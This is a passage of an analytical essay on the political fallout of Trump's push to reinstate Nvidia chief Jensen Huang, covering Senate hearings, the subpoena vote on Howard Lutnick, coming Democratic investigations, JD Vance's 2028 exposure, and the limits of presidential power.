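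The testimony that could hurt Trump most came out secondhand, through Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey. Kim said on Thursday that Teter had described having direct access to shape the Commerce Department's export rules before they were released. Kim said Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Businesses often comment on draft rules, and a supplier has reasons to ask customers how a change would affect them. But if Kim is right, access that Trump's own administration gave Nvidia let Chinese companies see American restrictions before the American public did. Republicans who want to blame only Huang would struggle to explain that.

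### The Senate hearing and the fight over Lutnick

Huang's first public hearing before Congress, on Thursday 3 December, lasted more than three hours. Tim Scott opened it by saying that national security had been jeopardized and "is still being jeopardized." Ten days earlier, the administration had told Nvidia's board that there was no such problem. Trump was the most prominent of those who considered Huang indispensable, but Scott told Huang that he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are."

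Huang told Scott he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. In 2025 he had insisted there was no evidence of chip diversion, and on Tuesday he had told the House committees only that he didn't deny the reports.

Katie Britt of Alabama, a Republican whose seat is up in 2028, suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Ricketts questioned his credibility and called for Nvidia's board members to be subpoenaed (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Scott and Warren signaled that they were open to subpoenaing the whole board.

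The committee's strongest action that day concerned Lutnick. According to Axios, people inside the administration had come to believe he was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hinted at this on CNBC, saying that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a list of national security concerns but that Commerce "has the pen." Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in 2025. Warren also raised at the hearing that Lutnick's family firm had owned Nvidia stock, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Crashes Out After Senators Grill Jensen Huang* (2026).

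Lutnick had already put off one date with the committee. On 2 December he promised to testify in public on 17 December, but only after repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and the White House's involvement. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, still demanded a vote on a subpoena the next day, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tillis Requests Vote to Subpoena Lutnick in Senate* (2026). The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear, Scott can now issue the subpoena without asking his colleagues again.

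Politico called this "a remarkable rebuke of a Trump Cabinet secretary" in a report that Corky (2026) posted on the Drudge Retort as *Senate Votes to Authorize Subpoena for Howard Lutnick*. The report also described Republicans as "fuming about his handling of the hearing," so some of their anger was at Lutnick's own evasiveness. Tillis, like Cornyn, had little to lose, because he had broken with Trump in 2025 and decided not to run again. He leaves the Senate in January.

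### Trump's change of tone

While senators were still questioning Huang, Trump spoke by phone to Maggie Haberman of the New York Times. Raw Story's *Trump strikes 'notably different tone' on Jensen Huang* (2026) presents the call as a change in tone. According to Talking Points Memo's *Huang’s Testi-pocalypse Is an Illustration of Trump’s Ebbing Power* (2026), Trump said Republicans should investigate as much as they felt they needed to.

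After the hearing, Trump mocked some of the senators on Truth Social. He asked for an investigation that was "strong, tough, and concise," and said that Huang, "the 'Babe Ruth'" of chips, must then be free to get on with his work. On Friday he told reporters that he had seen nothing that should force Huang out and that Nvidia could be "gone" without him. But he added, "I told Republicans you have to ask him whatever you have to ask him," according to Reuters' *Trump says he told Republicans to do what they want to do* (2026). Asked the same day whether Huang should stay on, he said that would be up to the Senate, although the Senate has no say in who runs Nvidia.

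Trump seems to have given Republicans this permission because he saw that he couldn't stop them and didn't want to be seen trying. The known remarks began when the hearing was already under way, and he would have had no reason to mock the people asking tough questions if he had welcomed those questions. If he did tell Republicans before the hearing, though, Britt and Ricketts weren't defying him.

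### Which Republican acts hurt Trump

In their posts of 23 November, Cornyn, Cotton and the others questioned the board's decision, but they could not reverse it and did not commit themselves to any action. Republican senators put up stronger resistance that same month over hemp. When the White House sought an exception to a coming ban on products containing THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis, Cotton warned that another delay would "threaten the entire bill" to fund the government. Fourteen Republican senators signed a letter against loopholes. Trump needed that bill, so they had something to bargain with. Kight reports no comparable threat over Nvidia.

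The subpoena vote was a real but limited loss for Trump. A committee controlled by his own party made sure that Lutnick, one of his cabinet secretaries, would have to answer questions in public about what officials knew. The White House helped arrange his appearance instead of resisting it. But the subpoena was conditional, and as of 6 December Scott had not needed to issue it. The committee also approved it by voice vote, so no Republican had to go on record as supporting it. If Lutnick defied a subpoena, the Senate could hold him in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute him.

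The transcript may hurt Trump more than the vote does. It contains sworn testimony about his calls, Vance's offer, the ballroom donation and Huang's habit of deleting messages. Democrats can use it as a starting point in January, and because Republican chairmen published it, Trump will find it hard to dismiss as a partisan invention. If Thune's call for new export controls leads to a law, Trump would also lose some of his freedom to decide which chips China can buy.

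Most of this would probably have happened without the reinstatement. Twenty-seven days before the House interview was 4 November, when Huang had not yet admitted the affair or resigned. Several congressional investigations were already under way when the board took him back, and Scott said his committee's members had been raising concerns about chip smuggling for months. The reports about Lutnick's delays on Megaspeed also predate 23 November.

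Republicans were restless for other reasons too. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump’s Iron Grip on the GOP Is Weakening on Capitol Hill* (2026) groups the grilling of Huang with disputes over spending, trade and warfare. Kight attributes the party's new boldness to its crushing defeat in the midterms, and she doesn't expect outright defiance to become routine. Huang was a convenient target for Republicans who already wanted some distance from Trump.

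Trump's intervention drew him into the committees' inquiries. Had Huang stayed away, they would have been questioning a former chief executive about chip sales and an affair, and the White House's main embarrassment would have been the administration's slow response to Megaspeed. The committees would have had no security assurance to challenge, no offer from the vice president to ask about and much less reason to consider subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board. Trump gave them all three in one weekend, when Republicans had unusually little to fear from him.

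## Democratic investigations, JD Vance and the 2028 election

Democrats will chair every committee in Congress from 3 January 2027. Until then they can question Trump's officials about Huang, but they need Republican votes to compel an answer. They will then have subpoena power for two years, until just after the 2028 presidential election. Trump can't run in that election, but Vance probably will.

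### What Democrats want to know

After Huang resigned but before his reinstatement, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. By 20 November, congressional Democrats were asking whether Nvidia had received preferential treatment in the Megaspeed case, according to Mollman's *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly told investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, gave it permission to contact them. The department said he had not authorized this in advance, which emails or phone records could probably confirm or disprove.

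The reinstatement raised new questions for Democrats. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026) reports their first reactions. Robert Garcia of California, the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, said no president who has invested in a company should take part in its board's decisions. Gregory Meeks asked why Trump had "put his thumb on the scale." Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had given Nvidia's board "input," and what it was.

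The party's leaders wanted broader investigations. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to use his party's "full power" to investigate wrongdoing by the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives. Hakeem Jeffries, his counterpart in the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation," but he named Nvidia, Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department as its targets, and he would have had nearly as much to investigate if Huang had not returned. The questions from Garcia, Meeks and Warren are a better measure of the trouble Trump caused himself by backing Huang, because all three concern what he and his officials did for Huang.

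Outside groups are helping to set the agenda for investigations. *Congress Must Investigate Economic and National Security Concerns Raised by Trump's Push* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, announces a brief on how Congress can investigate chip exports, conflicts of interest and White House pressure on Nvidia's board. White House spokesman Davis Ingle accused Democrats and the media of trying to "fabricate conflicts of interest," as Walker and Lotz report in *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement* (2026).

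### Nvidia will find it harder to refuse than the White House

A witness who defies a congressional subpoena risks up to a year in prison if the Justice Department prosecutes for contempt. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, each served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. But Joe Biden's Justice Department brought those cases, and Trump's is unlikely to prosecute a witness who defies a subpoena to protect him.

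A 1978 law lets the Senate go to federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company without the Justice Department's help. Senators voted to use it in 2016 against the head of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and within five months a judge ordered him to comply. The law doesn't cover executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. Committees that want answers from them often have to fight over executive privilege, which can take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but didn't question him until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

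If the White House tries to keep the weekend of the reinstatement private, Nvidia's directors are therefore the people most likely to reveal what happened. Vance's aides might refuse to say what he told Trump, but the directors would have little excuse for withholding what officials told them. If anyone mentioned export licenses or the Megaspeed case while urging the directors to take Huang back, a committee could find out by questioning them. No evidence has emerged that anyone did.

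Federal law also lets the chairs of the tax committees request anyone's tax returns from the Treasury, including the president's. Trump's returns would show his exact gains on any Nvidia shares he sold. House Democrats last requested his returns in April 2019 and received them in November 2022. At that pace, returns requested in January 2027 would arrive in the summer of 2030.

Delaying the investigations helps Trump but is riskier for his witnesses. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for contempt of Congress or for lying to it. Unless Trump pardons them, people who defy or mislead a committee in 2027 could be prosecuted under a new administration in 2029.

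### The risk for Nvidia, and for Democrats

The day after the reinstatement, the news outlet Punchbowl argued that Nvidia's board had damaged the company's image with Democrats, who were about to run Congress, by making a "deal" with Trump. Political Wire's *Nvidia Lands in the Eye of the Storm* (2026) quotes Punchbowl's warning that the directors had put Nvidia "in the eye of the looming Democratic hurricane" and that the American economy might be affected too.

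Democrats were already investigating Nvidia, so Punchbowl somewhat overstates how much the board's decision changed. But by bringing Huang back, the directors gave up a useful defense. A company with a new chief executive can blame the old one, promise to cooperate and wait for Congress to lose interest. The board also acted on assurances from an administration that Democrats want to investigate. Trump said he was protecting Nvidia for the sake of the economy, but his support for Huang may have made the next two years in Washington harder for the company.

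The investigations also carry a risk for Democrats. Walker and Lotz wondered how willing Congress would be to pursue a wider investigation after the market rallied on Huang's return. Lawmakers were still eager in early December, but one economist partly blamed Huang's Senate testimony for the fall in Nvidia's shares the next day. If Democratic hearings appear to shrink people's retirement savings, Trump will blame the Democrats, and some voters will agree with him. The chairs could reduce that risk, and do Trump more harm, by focusing more on his officials, his shares and the ballroom donation, and less on Nvidia's business.

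### Impeachment

On 23 November Schumer, Jeffries, Garcia and Wyden promised investigations, not impeachment. A Rasmussen Reports survey found that 76% of respondents expected Trump to be impeached, though they did not necessarily want it. A Verasight poll after the midterms found voters split on impeachment.

An impeachment would not necessarily have much to do with Nvidia, either. In December 2025, almost a year before the public had heard of Alice Huang, 140 House Democrats voted to keep alive an impeachment resolution from Al Green, a Texas Democrat.

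The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but the Senate needs 67 votes to convict and remove him. With 56 seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. Seven Republicans voted to convict Trump in 2021, the most ever to vote to convict a president of their own party. Removing Trump over Huang would also make Vance president, which would be an odd remedy because Vance helped Trump back Huang. Unless a committee finds evidence of a bribe, Trump's support for Huang is more likely to become one article in a broader impeachment than the reason for impeaching him.

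### The Democrats who may run in 2028

Cooper and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target*, reported for the Associated Press that the episode let possible presidential candidates speak "largely in unison." The candidates agreed that Huang's return was wrong but stressed different reasons.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona senator who is considering a run, said the decision showed companies that national security was less important than a relationship with Trump, and he worried that other businesses would learn the same lesson. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan senator and former CIA analyst, also called for national security oversight and said Trump cared more about making money than about security or the law.

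Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, accused Trump of "sheer corruption and weakness" and complained about a "rigged system" that protects people at the top. Ro Khanna made a similar complaint without calling anyone corrupt, writing that the rich and powerful shouldn't escape export controls "just because it props up the stock price." JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said Huang's return showed the greed and lack of accountability that voters had rejected in the midterms.

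Corruption is the hardest of these charges to use in 2028, because it is mostly about Trump's own shares and ballroom, and he won't be on the ballot. Democrats will have to connect it to the Republican nominee. Pritzker had already started, saying that Trump and Vance "will move mountains for tech billionaires." The complaint about a rigged system is easier to use against another Republican. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project and used to work for Democrats, called the leaders of big tech companies "the most unlikeable men in America" and said the system nonetheless seemed to work very well for them.

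Cooper and Kinnard also note that Democrats have no unified vision for AI, and the episode does little to give them one. Jeffries wants "ironclad" export controls in the annual defense bill, and Schumer promised to work with Republicans to keep powerful technology from the Chinese military. But John Thune and other Republicans also want tighter controls. Garcia's rule about presidents and the companies they invest in could become law, but it would apply to any company, not just those in AI. Neither idea addresses what Democrats would do for graduates who can't find work.

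Aya Ibrahim, a former State Department adviser now at the AI Now Institute, made an argument closer to AI policy. She told Axios that Nvidia is at the center of a web of deals that seems to depend on one individual, and that nobody should have that kind of influence. A party that took this seriously might use competition law to reduce Nvidia's market power, or fund alternatives to its chips. None of the possible candidates proposed anything like that in their statements in the Associated Press story.

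Their own records may be one reason. In June 2025 Shapiro celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania. Khanna has long represented the part of Silicon Valley where Nvidia is headquartered, and Pritzker is a billionaire. They can all still object to a favor for Huang, but they would find it harder to campaign against AI wealth in general.

### Why Vance is exposed

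Huang testified under oath that Vance had offered to reassure Nvidia's board. Ron Bonjean, a Republican strategist, said Vance had gone from "a peripheral figure in this corporate crisis" to a central one in a congressional investigation, according to Raw Story's *JD Vance suddenly turns into 'central figure' in the Nvidia scandal* (2026). Farrah Tomazin wrote in the Daily Beast's newsletter that Vance's "fingerprints" were on a scandal that could become a major liability in 2028, according to Raw Story's *'Major liability' for 2028 GOP race could come back to haunt Trump* (2026).

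Political Wire's *Vance Gets Veeped* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the episode reminds "increasingly tech-skeptical voters" of Vance's ties to Silicon Valley and muddies his position on China. Vance worked in venture capital before entering politics, and the technology investor Peter Thiel spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. According to Political Wire's *Huang’s Return Shows Vance’s Influence* (2026), a source told Semafor that Vance used such relationships to strengthen the case for Huang.

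Vance has answered by pointing to the lack of a criminal case. When a reporter asked about his role and national security, he replied, "We were told that he was under no investigation" (Jackson, 2026). *A Trial Lawyer Takes Apart JD Vance's 56 Seconds of Gaslighting*, the hostile commentary that quotes this reply, objects that an investigation nobody opened can't clear anyone. Vance has also said he had seen no evidence that Huang committed a crime. "We try people based on evidence," he said (Kuo, *Executive Branch-Nvidians*, 2026).

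That is a good rule for a courtroom, but the government refuses people security clearances over risks it never has to prove to a jury. Republicans who worry about China know this, and Vance will need a better answer on security before he debates any of them.

On 1 December, Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that every political lie takes a little more from a "well of trust," which was awkward because House committees were questioning Huang that day. In *JD Vance Is Trump's Nvidia Fall Guy. Cue the ‘Layla’ Piano Outro*, Hall (2026) says the talk looked much like a campaign speech and quotes Khanna calling Vance "the fall guy." Trump has claimed the deal as his own, but voters can't punish him in 2028, so Vance may get much of the blame.

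### Rubio's advantage

Marco Rubio is in a much better position with Republicans who worry about China. Semafor reported that he wrote a memo earlier in 2026 warning of counterintelligence risks from Huang's affair. *中 반도체 통제·젠슨황 복귀 놓고 트럼프 행정부 '두 쪽'* (정, 2026), drawing on the Washington Post and other American media, reports that Rubio warned Trump in May, and that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed Huang's return while Vance and Lutnick supported it.

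Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump’s secret maneuver* (2026) cites a CBS News report that the White House left Rubio out of the effort and that he was "particularly angry" when he heard the news. If CBS is right, the administration told Nvidia's board that Huang posed no security risk without involving Rubio, who is also Trump's national security adviser and is responsible for coordinating advice on such risks. This seriously weakens the assurance, which Vance helped to arrange.

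Rubio has not attacked Vance over it in public. Political Wire's *Marco Rubio Quietly Aligns with China Hawks* (2026) quotes The Hill describing him as balancing his "China hawk roots" against loyalty to the administration. He has little reason to say more while newspapers are already reporting his memo and his anger. Newsweek notes that he has indicated he wouldn't run if Vance did, and neither man has entered the race.

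The scandal could still hurt Rubio. John Shelton, policy chief at the group founded by former vice president Mike Pence, said it was "not great" for Vance, for Rubio or for anyone close to the administration. Wyden named Rubio alongside Trump and Vance when he said national security was for sale. A rival could also ask why Rubio stayed on after Trump ignored the warning Rubio gave him in May.

### What the polls say about Vance

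Vance had lost a great deal of support before he did anything for Huang.

| Poll of Republicans | Dates in 2026 | Vance | Rubio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | February | 52% | 20% |
| Emerson | July | 39% | 38% |
| Emerson | 14–16 November | 20% | 36% |
| Prolific | 30 November–1 December | 27% | 28% |

*JD Vance dealt 2028 blow against Marco Rubio in post-midterm poll* (Stanton, 2026) is the source of the Emerson figures. Matt Klink, a Republican strategist, told Stanton that the party's voters want a winner and Vance "carries the administration's baggage." *New Poll Shows Rubio Leading Vance in Key Early States* (York, 2026) also reported that Rubio led in early primary states. York's column appeared the day after the reinstatement, so the poll can't have captured much reaction to it.

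Vance did better in the later Prolific poll than in Emerson's, but the two companies use different methods, so the difference doesn't show that he recovered. Stevenson (2026), in *JD Vance has hidden advantage over Marco Rubio in 2028 race*, reports that Prolific questioned 446 people who planned to vote in the Republican contest. Rubio's one-point lead among them is far too small to show who is ahead.

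Prolific also found that 65% of respondents would seriously consider Vance and 55% would seriously consider Rubio. Among Rubio's own supporters, 65% said they would consider Vance. If backing Huang had made Vance unacceptable to many Republicans, the share willing to consider him should have been low. Vance was also the more popular second choice, by 27% to 17%. In a projected race between the two, he led by 42% to 36%, although Prolific did not consider that lead statistically significant.

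Prolific finished its survey on the day of Huang's closed-door interview, two days before Huang discussed Vance's offer in public, although the press had already been reporting Vance's role for a week. Prolific plans to question the same people again in December. That should be a better test than comparing two separate polls, because a change couldn't come merely from picking different people. It still won't prove that Nvidia caused any change.

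### Whether two years is long enough to forget

Vance could still recover. His support fell from 52% to 20% in nine months, so it could also rise quickly, and the general election is 23 months away. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Newsweek that the shifting polls showed how "unsettled" the race was.

Vance could take some comfort from George H.W. Bush's experience. In November 1986, the month Republicans lost the Senate, news broke that Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Bush, then vice president, wanted to succeed Reagan. Although a Democratic Congress held televised hearings the following summer, Bush won 40 states in 1988. But Reagan's approval had recovered to above 50% by then, while Trump's was below 40% in early December 2026. Bush also maintained that he had been "out of the loop," which Vance can't easily say now.

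Politico likens Vance's task to the one Biden gave Kamala Harris, of dealing with the root causes of migration, which became a problem for her in the 2024 campaign. Biden gave her that job in March 2021, but voters still remembered it more than three years later because migration remained a major issue. AI and China may well remain major issues too, keeping Vance's task in voters' minds, and Democratic chairs can schedule hearings whenever the subject starts to fade. Republicans will also judge him in less than two years, since the first primaries should come in early 2028.

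A strong market would help Vance. If Nvidia is thriving in 2028 and investigators have found nothing worse about Huang, Vance can say he stayed calm during a panic and protected people's savings. This may not win him many votes, because shareholders gave Trump little credit even in the week after the rally. More likely, reporters would stop asking him about Huang's return, which would help him nearly as much.

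Trump's own stake depends on who would replace Vance. If Republicans nominate Rubio instead and he wins, Trump would still have a president from his own party and probably a friendly Justice Department. If Vance wins the nomination but loses the election partly because of Huang, a Democrat will choose the next attorney general, and Trump will lose some of his protection from investigation just as he leaves office.

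## Presidential power: strength shown or limits exposed

Less than three weeks after the midterms, Trump got Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang, whom it had just refused. Ten days after the announcement, Trump was telling Republicans to investigate Huang as much as they felt necessary. Commentators first took the episode as proof that Trump could still get his way, but later drew the opposite conclusion.

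It matters which of them was right, because a reputation for power is useful. If directors and senators expect a president to win, many will give in without a fight, and he can save his favors and threats for the rest, whereas a president they expect to lose has to fight for everything.

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Establishing that Trump had this kind of power requires showing that Huang's return wouldn't have happened without his request, not just that he asked for it and got it.

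### How the reinstatement looked in its first days

In an analysis published on the evening of 23 November and carried by The Straits Times, Reuters treated the board's reversal as an early sign of how Trump can keep wielding power after losing Congress. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," Trump said in a nearly hour-long CNBC interview. He then posted a version of the photograph of himself raising his fist after the 2024 attempt on his life, with Huang in his place and a red bra hanging from Huang's hand.

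Thomas Alan Schwartz, a historian of the presidency at Vanderbilt University, told Reuters that Trump is willing to do things "in a very unorthodox manner," which describes his methods more than his power. Wright addresses power more directly when he observes that even a lame-duck president can still take action and make news. But making news is weak evidence of power, because any president can do it until his last day in office, and Trump would have made a lot of news even if the directors had turned him down.

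CNN's Stephen Collinson was less sure that the affair was a triumph. Quoted in Political Wire's *The Jensen Huang Scandal Has It All* (2026), he called Nvidia perhaps "the quintessential Trump melodrama" and imagined future historians puzzling over the "logic-defying spell" Trump cast over American politics. The elements he picked out included money, espionage and suspected corruption. He saw the affair as summing up the Trump era, which is different from saying that it extended presidential power.

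His colleague Aaron Blake (2026) emphasized the danger. *Trump's major risk on Jensen Huang* starts from the premise that Trump's political capital, his ability to get other people to go along with him, had hit a new low after the midterms. A president with plenty of political capital can withstand the backlash to an unpopular favor, but Trump was doing one for Huang with very little left.

On 9 November, two weeks before the reinstatement, CNN reported that the administration planned to use executive authority "with even greater force" after its midterm defeat (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Shows No Contrition After Midterms*, 2026). CNN was referring to the administration's fight against the impeachment of Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, which it called the first major test of Trump's power since the election. The next day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in Axios's *Trump plans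 imperial final act to his presidency* that Trump meant to govern "even more imperially."

Huang's return seems to fit that plan, but not perfectly. Executive authority means the powers that the law gives a president, such as directing the agencies under him. No law lets him appoint the head of a private company, so Trump had to rely on influence. By Dahl's definition, he had less of it than Monday morning's scene suggested, because the falling share price was also pushing the directors toward Huang.

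### Trump's earlier deals with companies

The directors also knew how Trump had treated other companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, cites a Council on Foreign Relations count showing that the Trump administration had announced 49 corporate investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. It had also won powers over companies in which it had not invested.

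| Company | Date | What Trump's administration got | What it had to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | June 2025 | A board member and a veto over plant closures | Approval of the company's sale |
| MP Materials | July 2025 | The largest shareholding | Pentagon money |
| Intel | August 2025 | A 10% stake | Federal grants |
| Nvidia | August 2025 | 15% of H20 sales to China | Export licenses |
| Nvidia | December 2025 | 25% of H200 sales to China | Export licenses |
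| Nvidia | November 2026 | Huang's return | Assurances to the board |

US Steel gave up the most control. Trump had campaigned against its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and the sale needed federal approval on national security grounds. He let it through after Nippon gave the government the right to name a board member and to block the company from idling plants, cutting production or moving jobs overseas. The administration soon used this power. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after officials objected.

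To increase American output of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, the Pentagon bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials. That deal was far more conventional than the government's 15% share of Nvidia's H20 sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and at the end of August 2025 Nvidia said the government still hadn't published a rule to put the arrangement into effect.

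Intel is the closest precedent for Huang's case, because Trump began his campaign there by demanding, on 7 August 2025, that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later, Trump changed his mind, and Tan kept his job. By the end of August, the government had agreed to convert grants into shares and become Intel's largest shareholder. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

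Trump treated ties to China as a reason to get rid of Tan, but fifteen months later he brushed aside a suspicion of Chinese spying to bring back Huang. The cases differ, since Tan had invested in Chinese companies, while Huang may have been the target of a spy. But nobody publicly settled the question about China in either case before Trump made up his mind, and both men had talked to him personally. Other executives could easily conclude that a good relationship with the president matters more than resolving such questions.

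### What was new about choosing a chief executive

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), described the weekend as "an unprecedented campaign" by a president to make a company's board do what he wanted. It added that Trump had not heard of Huang when his second term began.

Presidents have pressured companies into backing down before. In April 1962, US Steel raised its prices and most of its rivals followed. John F. Kennedy denounced them at a press conference, his Justice Department began an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon steered orders toward cheaper suppliers. The companies gave in within three days.

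Governments have also picked or removed chief executives. In September 2008 George W. Bush's Treasury secretary chose a new head for the insurer AIG while the Federal Reserve was lending it $85 billion. The following March, Barack Obama's advisers made Rick Wagoner resign as chief executive of General Motors before giving the company more aid.

AIG and General Motors needed public money to survive, so the government acted much like a lender that insists on new management. Nvidia had just reported record sales and hadn't asked for money. Trump also restored an executive who had resigned over his own conduct, while Obama had removed one whose company was failing. The Journal's description of the move as "unprecedented" is fair if it means no president had pressed a profitable company, with no public money at stake, to hire a particular person.

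Trump also got no written agreement. The government's powers over US Steel and its shares in Intel will pass to later administrations, but his influence over who runs Nvidia lasts only as long as the directors care what he wants.

Trump may have done more than recommend Huang to the board. Osmonbekov reports that Trump said he had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. Nvidia's announcement mentioned only national security, and the attorney general's assurance concerned Huang's own legal position. If Osmonbekov's account is right, the promises also covered the company's legal risks, including the SEC's questions about its accounts.

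That report can be read in two ways. Trump may have meant only that taking back a man under suspicion wouldn't count against Nvidia, or he may have offered to overlook the company's own violations if it did as he asked. The second would be power in Dahl's full sense, because a promise to spare a company that obeys is hard to distinguish from a threat to punish one that doesn't. Trump's exact words could help settle which he meant, but Osmonbekov only paraphrases them. Asking the directors what Trump said would therefore be more useful to Democratic investigators than asking who phoned whom.

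### State capitalism and the objection from the right

The Wall Street Journal's conservative editorial page titled its piece on the affair "Nvidia and Trump's State Capitalism." Under state capitalism, the government steers major decisions at private companies or owns stakes in them. Americans mostly use the term for China, so it's a harsh label for a Republican president's policy.

The complaint predates the scandal. Greg Ip, the Journal's economics commentator, used the same term in August 2025, when Trump was demanding Tan's resignation and a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. That month Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, asked whether the government owning part of Intel would be a step toward socialism.

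Believers in free markets can make this objection even if they think Huang is the best person for the job, because they object to who makes the decision. Shareholders lose money when directors choose badly, and they can vote the directors out. A president answers to different people and has other concerns, such as this month's share prices, his friendships and the next election. Once executives see that he can rescue a career, they have reason to spend more time on him and less on their products.

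The precedent should also worry Republicans. If they accept that Trump may choose the head of a chip company because the economy depends on the company, they will struggle to object when a Democratic president wants to replace the head of an oil company to protect the climate.

An expert in Osmonbekov's article uses the phrase "chaotic state capitalism," which adds the complaint that nobody can predict what Trump will want. China's Communist Party publishes five-year plans and appoints the heads of the biggest state-owned companies, so a Chinese manager can at least find out what officials expect. When Nvidia's directors refused Huang on 17 November, they could reasonably have been confused about what Trump wanted, because he had changed his position twice in a week.

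White House spokesman Matthew Middleton offered a general defense of the administration's deals, telling Osmonbekov that its investments focus on "securing and reshoring America's critical supply chains." That defense works well for rare earth magnets but poorly for Huang, whose company has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Jeffrey Towson, an AI research analyst who used to teach at Peking University, offered one that fits Huang better, calling him "almost a national asset."

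If Huang is a national asset, protecting him could be part of a president's job. The Employment Act of 1946 commits the government to promoting employment, production and purchasing power. A president who sincerely believes that one company's troubles threaten all three can fairly call those troubles his concern.

But the 1946 law sets a goal without giving a president any power over private boards. The argument from duty also has no obvious limit. Apple and Microsoft are large holdings in people's retirement funds too, so by Trump's reasoning he should have a say in who runs them if their shares fall far enough. Bush's and Obama's rescues could end when the government sold its shares, but Trump's protection of Nvidia has no similar end point.

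Republican politicians can object to Huang's return as "state capitalism" without calling Trump corrupt or soft on China. The objection may therefore lose him allies, but it is unlikely to lose him many votes, because few voters will ever use the term.

### The opposite reading after the hearings

At Thanksgiving, Trump still fully supported Huang. He said Huang was "absolutely fine" and that he had "a lot of information" to support this (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns*). A week later, Huang had testified in both chambers of Congress, and the commentary on Trump's power had reversed.

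Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, wrote on 4 December that Trump had succeeded in putting Huang back at Nvidia on 23 November and then "basically cut him loose" on 3 December. The site found it especially notable that Trump had phoned the New York Times himself, as if he wanted Republicans to know quickly that investigating Huang was not a test of loyalty. It added that Huang's loudest supporters, the leaders of the big technology companies, went quiet after the Senate hearing.

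Talking Points Memo argues that the technology billionaires moved to the right in 2023 and 2024, and that Trump's second term then gave his allies among them something close to official impunity. Huang joined this group late. If Trump could no longer protect him from harsh public questioning by Republicans, the others had to wonder whether their own friendship with Trump would still protect them, with Democrats about to take over.

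"Cut him loose" goes too far, since Trump was still defending Huang the next day. Talking Points Memo itself says the break may not be "quite that total." The executives' silence is also weak evidence, because they had reason to avoid praising the witness the day after a bad hearing.

Peter Baker of the New York Times reached a similar conclusion on 6 December, though he did not claim that Trump had dropped Huang. In the passage quoted by Political Wire, Baker writes that Trump misjudged the politics "so utterly that it has left him isolated," when both parties were already starting to look beyond him. Trump seemed surprised that Republicans did not fall in line and was learning, in Baker's words, about "the new limits of his ability to dictate reality."

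On the day Jensen Huang was reinstated, Trump announced that an investigation had cleared him. According to the CNN reporter Alayna Treene, in Raw Story, Trump also said that he still didn't believe Alice Huang was a spy, and that if Megaspeed had resold Nvidia's chips to China, that wouldn't necessarily be Jensen Huang's fault. For most of the previous decade, Republicans in Congress had tended to repeat such statements or keep quiet about them, but this time they put Jensen Huang under oath.

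Trump's isolation is harder to judge. Vance defended the decision in public, and slightly more Republican voters liked it than disliked it. But when the Senate Banking Committee voted to authorize a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, no Republican member audibly objected. On this issue, at least, Baker's description of Trump as isolated fits his position in the Senate better than in the party as a whole.

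### Power over a board and power over Congress

The episode can both show Trump's strength and expose his limits, because a president may have more power over some people than others. Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960), still a standard work on the subject, that presidents get most of what they want by persuasion, and that their ability to persuade depends heavily on what other people need from them.

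Nvidia's directors needed a great deal from Trump. His administration was investigating the company's customers, controlled its export licenses and held the only evidence on whether Huang was a danger. The board was small and met in private, and Trump needed it to agree to only a single decision.

Republican senators needed almost nothing from Trump on this matter. They can call witnesses themselves, and being tough on China is popular with their voters. A single senator can publicly embarrass an administration, so persuading a majority of them was not enough. To keep the affair quiet, Trump needed dozens of politicians to hold back at the same time, a month after they had learned from an election that standing close to him was risky.

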